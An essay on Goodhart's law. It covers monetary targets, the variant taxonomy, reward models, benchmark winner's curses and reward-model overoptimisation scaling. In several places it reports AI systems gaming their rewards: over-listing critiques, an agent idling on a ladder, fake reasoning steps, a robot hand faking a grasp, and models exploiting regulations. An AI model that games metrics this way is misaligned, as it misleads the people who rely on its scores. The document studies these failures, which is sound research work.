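# Goodhart's law in AI: how metrics distort AI systems and the organisations that use them, and whether generality makes it worse

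## What is Goodhart's law, and where do metrics steer AI systems?

Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a number which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people use the number to steer behaviour towards that goal. In an early case, managers at an American employment office judged staff by how many cases each of them handled. Staff raised their counts with quick interviews that did little to get anyone a job, and the service got worse. Rating staff instead by the number of people they placed in work led them to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglect the ones who most needed help.

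The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy. It matters for AI because developers train systems to raise a score and use other scores to choose between them, and the organisations that adopt these systems manage their use with further metrics.

### Monetary targets and a throwaway line

Central banks want low inflation but cannot set it directly. In the 1970s several adopted the growth of the money supply as an intermediate target, which they hoped to control and which seemed to move with incomes and prices. Goodhart had helped supply the evidence in a 1970 article with Andrew Crockett, which found what looked like quite a stable relationship between money and the economy (*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, 2018). In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed money and credit. In *Problems of Monetary Management*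 (1975, reprinted 1984), Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his later account reposted on a central-banking blog, describes what prompted the remark. The relationships between money and incomes had broken down in many countries, and the oil shock and inflation of those years could account for some of that. But the breakdown looked worst for whichever measure of the money supply each country had picked as its target. He meant the line as a joke and had only "limited empirical observation" behind it. The way countries chose their targets could also explain part of the pattern. Each had picked the measure with the steadiest record so far, and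 the best record out of several is likely to look worse later even if nobody tries to control the measure.

People often cite Britain's own targets as the demonstration of the law, but the law predates them. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, a history by an economist who worked under Goodhart at the Bank, dates the first published target to July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference. The target applied to broad money, roughly cash plus bank deposits. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made it the centrepiece of a multi-year plan against inflation, but broad money kept overshooting. In October 1986 the Governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, conceded in the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money* that the country had hit only two of its last six annual targets, one of them after the government had raised the permitted range. The link between broad money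 and incomes had become steadily less predictable since 1980, and he publicly questioned whether to keep the target. The Chancellor dropped it in the 1987 Budget. A Treasury minister told Parliament that broad money had grown by 19% in 1986–87 (Hansard, 1987). That year's Budget speech kept a target range of 2 to 6% for narrow money, which is mostly cash (Hansard, 1987).

This is a weaker illustration than its reputation suggests. Inflation, which the target was meant to reduce, fell from a peak of over 20% to around 3%, although critics blamed the policy for deepening a recession. The Governor attributed the broken relationship to the end of exchange and lending controls around 1980 and to the competition between banks and building societies that followed. In his account, nobody was gaming the figure. It is also unclear how regular the relationship was to begin with. The Governor said that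 policymakers chose the target because they believed broad money and incomes moved together fairly predictably, whereas Hotson recalls an internal note of 1977 that found no simple equation for broad money, and describes the target as a device for restraining government spending. The relationship did fail while it was under pressure, but it is unclear how far the pressure caused the failure.

### Campbell's broader claim, and the popular wording

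Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, was working on a similar idea by 1969. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits him with probably having the idea first. Under Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the process it monitors.

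His police example shows both. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, and officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which corrupted the measure. Plea bargaining to raise the rate was worse because it changed who got punished, and how much. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, because each confession raised the clearance rate.

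Campbell also described a schools experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching but lost this value when the scores became the goal. His closest equivalent to a control group came from Chicago, where people distrusted the vote counts despite extensive safeguards but trusted the census, which had hardly any. He attributed this to the jobs and money that depended on the votes, whereas almost nothing political had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

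The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's essay on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was adapting a similar phrase that Keith Hoskin had published the year before, in a chapter on the history of accountability. She was concerned that procedures for assessing universities were damaging them.

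These are different claims, and the differences matter for AI. Goodhart's is about prediction. A policymaker who relies on a past correlation will find that it no longer holds, whether or not anyone cheats. This is close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under an old policy mislead because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Goodhart thought his version somewhat more general, since the authorities also have an incentive to show that they have met their target, and may ignore manipulation they notice. Campbell's claim is about people and institutions under pressure. It adds damage to the process itself, and it treats the effect as a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence leaves out both the mechanism and the degrees. Taken literally, it means that every target ruins its measure at once, which can't be right, given the real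 improvements in business, medicine and education that Manheim attributes to managing by metrics.

People now use "Goodhart's law" for all of these ideas. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which AI researchers often use as a starting point, remarks that the wider readings may have made the term ambiguous. It begins with the narrower idea of over-optimisation, in which people use a metric to improve a system until pushing further stops helping or starts to do harm. This can happen in four ways, which call for different remedies.

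### Goals, measures and metrics

The *goal* is what the people in charge want, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the employment office, the goal is for people who need work to find suitable jobs. A *measure* is a number that carries information about the goal. The count of cases was a reasonable measure while nothing depended on it, since a busy office probably was helping more people than an idle one. It became a *metric*, or target, when managers began to reward staff based on it. A *proxy* is a metric used as a stand-in for something harder to measure, as the count of cases was for help given. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly rewards, selection or training push behaviour towards a higher metric. Using the count to decide who keeps their job creates far more pressure than posting it on a noticeboard.

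Manheim observes that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed the goal is understood and coherent, and that this assumption often fails. A committee whose members want different things may be unable to find a metric that rises when each of them is better off. His main example is education. People want it to produce future scholars, employable workers, satisfied lives and informed citizens, and those aims sometimes conflict.

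### How a language model is trained and tested

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. In *pretraining*, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. This produces a good predictor of text but not necessarily a good assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on the internet may be another question or a wrong answer. Developers therefore usually go on to train the model to imitate examples of good answers.

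The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score (the *reward*), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats a very large number of times, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on where the score comes from.

For qualities that only people can judge, such as helpfulness or tone, it often comes from a *reward model*. Human raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They cannot do this for millions of answers, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. In the common version, the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and training fits those numbers to the raters' choices by the rule

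probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal values of *r* mean even odds, and a lead of 2 for A means that raters are predicted to prefer A about 88% of the time. During reinforcement learning, this predicted preference replaces the raters. Training therefore relies on two proxies, either of which can be inaccurate: *r* stands in for the raters' choices, which stand in for what would really serve the user.

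Some tasks allow an automatic test instead. A computer can run a program the model wrote and check whether its outputs are correct, or compare the model's answer to a maths problem with an answer key. These tests cost little and require little human judgement, but they cover only what their designers thought to include.

A *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points attached, falls between the two. For a question about chest pain, it might give five points for advice to call an ambulance and take off three for an invented drug dose. Another language model usually does the grading, which brings back some of the uncertainty of the reward model.

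A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. It might be several hundred maths problems, for instance, with the share of correct answers as the score. Whether the same problems and answer key serve as a benchmark or a training reward depends only on how someone uses the results.

### Where the pressure comes in

In training, the metric is the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to increase it, without anyone needing to intend the result. If raters slightly favoured longer answers, the reward model will probably have picked that up, and answers will get longer whether or not the extra words help. This is quite close to Goodhart's original remark, because score and quality were correlated in the answers the raters saw, and training then puts pressure on that correlation.

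Developers use benchmark scores, user votes and safety test results to choose which model to release, and customers use them to choose which to buy. These metrics mainly influence people, such as the researchers who decide what training data to add, which of many candidate versions to ship and which results to publish. A single test does not change a model's parameters, but picking the top scorer out of fifty versions still creates optimisation pressure. Goodhart's point about the authorities also applies, since developers often run and report the tests of their own models.

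Organisations also use metrics to manage the AI systems they have bought. They may track the share of staff who use a system each week, or the number of customer enquiries it closes without human help. Employees, managers and the firms that sell the software all respond to those figures. Campbell's law applies here, and people may also come to treat the metric as the goal, which management researchers call surrogation. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, can respond to the metric too. If it is told to close as many enquiries as possible, it may change its behaviour immediately, without further training.

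A metric used in one of these places can also affect another. Once buyers care about a benchmark, developers have a reason to build training tasks that resemble it, so a metric that was first used to choose models ends up shaping their parameters.

A spam filter does one task, and counting its two kinds of error (junk let through, real mail blocked) captures most of what its owner wants from it. A *general-purpose system* is an AI system for many kinds of task, including ones its makers never listed. The same assistant may draft a contract and explain a diagnosis, which require different things of a good answer. This leads to the claim that generality worsens Goodhart's law, because the more purposes a system has, the more metrics its makers need, and the more of what people care about goes unmeasured while training and selection optimise for what is measured.

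## How does a metric come apart from its goal?

Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They sort these effects by what breaks the relationship: ordinary noise (regressional), a move into unfamiliar conditions (extremal), an action that raises the metric directly rather than by advancing the goal (causal), or another agent with different aims (adversarial). Several can happen at once, but the distinction is useful because a remedy for one may not work on another.

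Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, such as picking the highest scorer from a list of finished models. Causal effects require someone to intervene to raise the metric. Only adversarial effects require an agent that games the metric, so a metric can badly mislead an organisation even when everyone in it is honest.

### Luck in the winning score

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement error. Suppose that

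metric = goal + noise

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the goal. A model can reach a very high score by being very good or by being lucky, and most top scorers are a bit of both. Anyone who selects for high scores therefore also selects for luck.

If the goal and the noise both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), there is a formula for how much of a high score to believe:

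expected goal above average = metric above average × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of noise)

If the noise and the goal have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a model that scores 20 points above average on the metric has an expected lead of only 10 points on the goal. With a better test, whose noise variance is a quarter of the goal's, the fraction would be 0.8 and the expected lead for the same score would be 16 points.

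In this simple case, a model that scores 10 points above average on the metric has an expected true lead of only 5. The top scorer is still the best bet, but its score tends to overstate its quality. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, selecting harder on the metric can become useless or even harmful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions, which played no part in the selection. When the loop reused the same 16 test questions in every round, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its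 held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate check with 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average candidate in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, so the figure of one half in the worked case is at the optimistic end of that range.

A noisy test can make a system worse when most of the options are worse than what they would replace. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the new instructions improved on the old ones. Hu and Tang show that if every candidate is slightly harmful and the test is too noisy to reveal it, a loop of this kind will keep accepting candidates that score well by chance. Each accepted change looks like an improvement while real performance falls. This decline appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones, so it is possible but not the usual result.

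Public leaderboards have a milder version of the problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the paper estimates that 0.9 points of this came from luck in which tasks the benchmark happened to contain. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

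People can reduce the overstatement in high scores by shrinking them towards the average, or by selecting on one measure and reporting another whose errors are independent. They can also use more test items, but the overstatement falls inversely with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law does not seem to have been about this kind of failure. The objection has some merit, since this kind can occur without anyone changing their behaviour. But from the outside it looks much like the other kinds. It may explain some of the central banks' disappointment with their monetary targets, and anyone who wants to blame the pressure for the disappointment has to subtract that part first.

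### Beyond the familiar range

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the highest scores lie outside the range in which anyone has seen the metric and the goal move together.

A metric can diverge from its goal because the model behind it is too simple. Suppose an answer of *w* hundred words has a quality of 10*w* − *w*². Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words then have qualities of 9, 16 and 21. These points lie close to a straight line, so a reward model fitted to them might well learn that every extra hundred words adds 6 points. It would give a 1,000-word answer a score above 60, although its real quality is 0.

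The relationship between a metric and its goal can also change abruptly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the goal equals the metric plus *x* up to some threshold, and the metric plus *y* beyond it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. No amount of data from calmer days would reveal this error.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. They first rewarded it for recall, the share of the human criticisms that also appeared in the model's list. Recall is a sensible measure for lists of ordinary length, but it doesn't penalise extra criticisms, and the model learned to produce far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. The researchers switched to a score that also penalised criticisms with no human match,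 but after long training the model began to repeat the same criticism. They then told the grader to check for repetition first.

Held-out data may not catch this kind of failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate on average, the historical data come from random assignment, and analysts keep separate samples for fitting and evaluation. Choosing the option with the best predicted result still leads to a corner where data are sparse and the prediction is badly wrong. The promised benefit can be large and the real one zero. A held-out sample of ordinary cases hardly covers that corner either. (The title says "winner's curse", a name people more often use for the regressional kind.)

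So the remedy is different, and is to stop optimising while the outputs still resemble those on which somebody checked the metric, or to keep collecting new judgements as the outputs change. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats both regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable. These views are compatible because people cannot remove all the error from a metric but can decide how far to trust it and how hard to optimise for it.

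### Moving the number without its cause

In *causal* Goodhart, the metric and the goal go together for a reason, and somebody raises the metric in a way that bypasses the reason. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three patterns, where an arrow means "causes":

- **goal ← shared cause → metric.** Results on two school tests agree partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills the whole class in test-taking, that difference between pupils shrinks, and results on one test become a poorer guide to results on the other.
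- **goal → intermediate step → metric.** Somebody sets the intermediate step directly. The metric rises, but it no longer carries any information about the goal.
- **goal → metric, with the metric altered by hand.** A teacher changes the grades.

A metric can stop tracking its goal even if the relationship between them was correctly understood before anyone intervened. Wind speed records may be a good guide to where to build windmills until there are so many windmills that they slow the wind. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (2025) that when a system learns from data and ignores the causal structure, its proxy can be misaligned with the goal.

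Citations and reliability in AI answers can share a cause, because careful research tends to produce both a reliable answer and a good list of sources. The number of citations is therefore some guide to reliability. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes between answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim next to them were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29 in the statistical model), but so were irrelevant citations (0.27). A developer who trained on such votes would reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones.

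The study measured what voters preferred and does not show that a model learned to pad its answers. Replacing the voters with AI judges might change the incentive to pad. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), two of four AI judges were less likely to choose an answer with more citations, one by 12.8 percentage points. The other two showed no significant effect.

A person choosing between two finished answers could still find the citation count somewhat useful, because choosing doesn't change why the citations are there. Problems start when training causes the model to add citations. The remedy is to test whether raising the metric that way also improves the goal, in this case by adding citations to some answers and checking whether those answers become more reliable.

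### Rewarding a means

A related mistake is to reward a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for such a step can ruin the result.

The example is a world with three states: the common state, the means and the end. In the common state, a system earns nothing, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance, ε, of reaching the means. At the means, the system loses 1 point per step, but it can go straight to the end, where it earns a large prize *M* and then returns to the common state.

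Take ε = 1/100 and *M* = 1,000. A system that always moves on needs an average of 102 steps per round: 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 999 points per round, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the designers mistakenly give 50 points, a twentieth of the prize, for each step at the means. Moving on then scores 1,050 points per round, or about 10.3 per step, while staying at the means scores 50 per step. The system therefore scores highest by staying there for ever, which loses 1 point of true reward per step, the worst possible result in this world.

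The same problem can arise with fractions other than a twentieth. The *value* of a state is the reward that people can expect to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the reward function mixes even a little of this value into the reward for the state itself, the best-scoring system will stay at the means instead of collecting the prize, provided the prize is large enough and the wait for another attempt is long enough.

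Raters who compare two unfinished attempts may well prefer the one that looks more likely to succeed, but the usual way of fitting a reward model treats their choice as a judgement of what each attempt has achieved so far. In an idealised case with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant.

Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent, trained on a learned reward, stayed on the top rung indefinitely. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar failure in a language model rewarded for individual reasoning steps. Steps that looked like thinking scored much better than others, and the model learned to think without solving the problem. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder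 that is rewarded for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. A cured patient would earn it no more reward, so the therapist would earn the most by prompting short periods of resistance and never building up to the longer ones that a cure requires.

The theorem covers only the three-state world. According to the paper, the problem is also likely elsewhere when the goal is hard to reach often and the intermediate step is easy to repeat but worth little in itself. Rewarding only the goal would avoid this, but the system would then get little feedback and learn slowly, which is why designers reward intermediate steps. A classic solution, published by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999, is to reward progress and take the reward back when progress is lost, so that going round in circles earns nothing.

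### When somebody games the metric

In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent that knows about the metric manipulates it for its own purposes. Suppose again that metric = goal + *X*, but the agent can now influence *X*. A buyer might choose the model with the best score on a public benchmark. That score reflects both real ability and familiarity with the test questions, so a seller can raise it by making the model more familiar with the questions. The buyer is then more likely to choose a model with a high *X*, which may be no use to the buyer.

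Sometimes the incentive itself creates the conflict. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + metric

The agent then raises the metric by changing something the authorities had not considered, because it had never varied before. For example, nobody had bred cobras until there was a bounty on them.

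An AI system can be the agent that exploits a metric. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends the idea of reward hacking from artificial reward signals to real-world regulations. It argues that reinforcement learning in a regulated setting can lead models to exploit the rules without anyone prompting them to misbehave.

Whether a trained model counts as an adversary is partly a matter of definition. If training makes longer answers more probable, the model need not represent the metric, and the failure is extremal or causal. The term "adversary" fits more naturally when a model has information about how the scoring works and acts on it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. This seems fair, because an agent does its damage through the other three mechanisms, by adding to the noise, pushing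 into extremes or altering the metric directly, although it also searches for weaknesses that chance would seldom hit.

Secrecy helps only with this kind of divergence. People can hide the metric, change it often, or make less depend on it. Secrecy is less effective against an agent that can guess what is being measured, and it doesn't prevent high scores that are due to luck. Xu and colleagues point out that the winner's curse persists on private benchmarks too.

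### Qualities that nobody rewards

Most goals have several parts, and a metric may leave some out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens to the missing parts.

In the model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and their overall utility rises with each of them. They reward an AI system for only *J* of these, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. The system gradually changes the world to raise its proxy score, which increases with each rewarded attribute and does not depend on the rest.

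If this process settles in a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its floor (Theorem 1). If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers reward the system only for ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The path below also assumes a particular starting point and a floor of zero, which are not in the paper.

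| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Proxy (first two) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the proxy reaches 10, utility rises with it, and anyone who checked would conclude that the proxy worked. After that, each further cut in diversity adds less ad revenue. At the start, cutting diversity from 7 to 6.9 frees enough to raise ad revenue from 1 to about 1.55. By the third row, cutting diversity from 1 to 0.9 raises ad revenue only from 7 to about 7.01. Utility falls by nearly 2 points during the last 1% of the proxy's increase. This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand the metric or intend any harm. Finding the turning point in a real system is a separate, empirical problem.

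Theorem 1 leaves open whether the final state is bad, but Theorem 2 shows that it is under two conditions. The first is *compactness*, which means that for any level of utility *u*, the affordable states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than *u*. The second is that an unrewarded attribute can fall far enough. Given compactness, for any *u*, any such incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, full optimisation drives utility down to *u* or lower if the attribute's floor is low enough. The theorem also shows that compactness is necessary for this guarantee.

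*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example of how much the final utility can depend on the floor, the lowest value an attribute can take. Utility is the sum of two attributes, *x* and *y*, which must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. If the floor for *y* is 0, optimising the proxy brings both *x* and utility to about 4.25. If the floor is −10, *x* ends only slightly higher, at 4.32, but utility falls to about −5.7.

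Neth uses the example to argue that Theorem 2 proves less than it seems to. With the floor at 0, a world that starts at (3, 3) loses from the optimisation, but one that starts at (2, 2) gains slightly. Similarly, if the content system had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with much of its capacity unused, utility would have risen from 12 to 14.1. Theorem 2's unlimited losses cannot occur in the content system, because a negative attribute has a positive square and so uses up resources instead of freeing them.

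Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some unrewarded attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they started. The content system satisfies this condition at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, because the highest possible utility with diversity at zero is 17.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The start at (1, 1, 7, 7) fails it, but utility still ends lower because the system reduces two attributes at once.

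These results describe where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes. They also assume that everything competes for the same resources, which is often false. A language model can get better at algebra without getting worse at spelling. The results apply best where qualities do compete, for example for space in a short answer or for a user's attention. When people care about more things, a metric can leave out more of them, but whether the omissions do harm depends on that competition.

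One remedy is to hold the unrewarded attributes at their current levels. This is safe but can prevent improvement. The content system's starting point already uses the whole budget of 100, so with diversity and well-being fixed at 7 it could not improve at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the proxy as the world changes.

A proxy that rewards every attribute can still fail if it weights them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They prove that some proxy of this kind leads to the worst state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the content example, that could be (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would produce such a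 proxy. Milder errors do much less damage. If the designers used a weighted sum that gave the first two attributes three times the weight of the others, the system would end near (6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2), with a utility of 17.9, which is below the possible 20 but higher than where it started.

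## How hard can a metric be pushed before it does harm?

A metric can track its goal well across ordinary outputs and still turn harmful after a modest amount of selection. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward |
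|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% another feature that raters happened to favour. The third answer is rare and poor but has a lot of that feature, so it gets the highest reward. Across the model's usual answers, the correlation between reward and quality is still 0.88, which would make this a good metric by most standards.

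Gans shows that hard enough reinforcement learning on this reward leads the model to give only the third answer. A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, makes it easier to see how quality changes as optimisation pressure increases. The model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger *n* means more pressure. The developer keeps the third answer if it appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98^n, and the second only if all *n* answers are the second, which has a probability of 0.49^n. Otherwise the developer keeps the first. The figures below follow from these probabilities and are not in the paper.

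| Samples (*n*) | Third answer wins | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

With up to four samples, selection mostly replaces second answers with first ones. Beyond four, few second answers remain to be replaced, and extra samples mainly produce the third answer. With 19 or more samples, quality is lower than with no selection. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

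Where quality peaks depends on how rare the bad answer is. If its probability were 0.002 instead of 0.02, with the other two answers sharing the rest equally, quality would peak at eight samples and would not fall below its starting level until 180. A developer who read 100 ordinary answers beforehand would have an 82% chance of missing the bad one.

### Distance from the starting model

The number of samples measures the pressure in best-of-n, but reinforcement learning has no such number. Researchers usually measure the pressure in both by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

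KL = sum over all outputs of: new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

KL is zero if nothing has changed and large when the new system often produces outputs that the old one hardly ever produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. In the example, KL is 0.47 nats at four samples and 3.10 nats at 100. Nearly all of the 3.10 comes from the third answer, whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.87.

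When no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It grows slowly, from 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples to 10 nats at 60,000.

### Experiments with a stand-in for the raters

The rise and fall also occurs in real language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements, using models from the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. In this setting the gold score is the goal by definition, and it costs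 little to measure.

Two formulas fitted the results, where *d* is the square root of KL and the starting model scores zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors offset that usefulness. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak.

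Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them. The second cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

β fell as proxy reward models got larger, smoothly enough to predict the peak gold score for a given size. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the language model being optimised made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models over-optimise sooner, but it comes from only two sizes of an old model.

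A KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. When they plotted both methods against the proxy's score, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The same pattern appears in the three-answer example, where an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward, reaches a peak quality of 0.862, compared with 0.844 for best-of-n.

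The researchers mainly blame the fall in the gold score on extremal failure, meaning that optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. Ordinary measurement error cannot explain the fall, because independent, normally distributed noise would slow the rise in the score but never reverse it. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

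In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data, which the earlier study had varied without finding a clear law. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then looked for the best number of samples on 128 prompts not used in training.

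Their theory treats the task as choosing among random options with the help of noisy comparisons. In that model, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and KL)

where *M* is the number of comparisons. The KL worth spending therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by about 41%.

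The measured peaks fitted this well. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation between peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data support the slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

The theory puts a limit on how much quality can rise, but it does not predict the later fall. In the paper's main construction, the proxy is the best estimate of quality that the comparisons allow. Optimising such an estimate never lowers expected quality, which levels off instead. Quality falls only if the reward model uses its data poorly, for instance by giving confident scores to answers unlike any in that data. Aouad and colleagues also note that other researchers have found a rise and fall in quality with training methods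 that use no separate reward model.

Both studies used a gold model as the goal instead of human raters. That model is itself a reward model, so these curves leave out any errors the raters make. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, which even a perfect model of those raters would have rewarded.

### Why the largest errors matter most

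The curves describe particular reward models. Whether a turning point should exist at all depends on how the metric's errors are distributed, especially on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the *tail* of the distribution).

Suppose again that metric = goal + error, and that the goal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error follows the same distribution, about half of any high score comes from the goal, so the expected goal keeps rising with the score.

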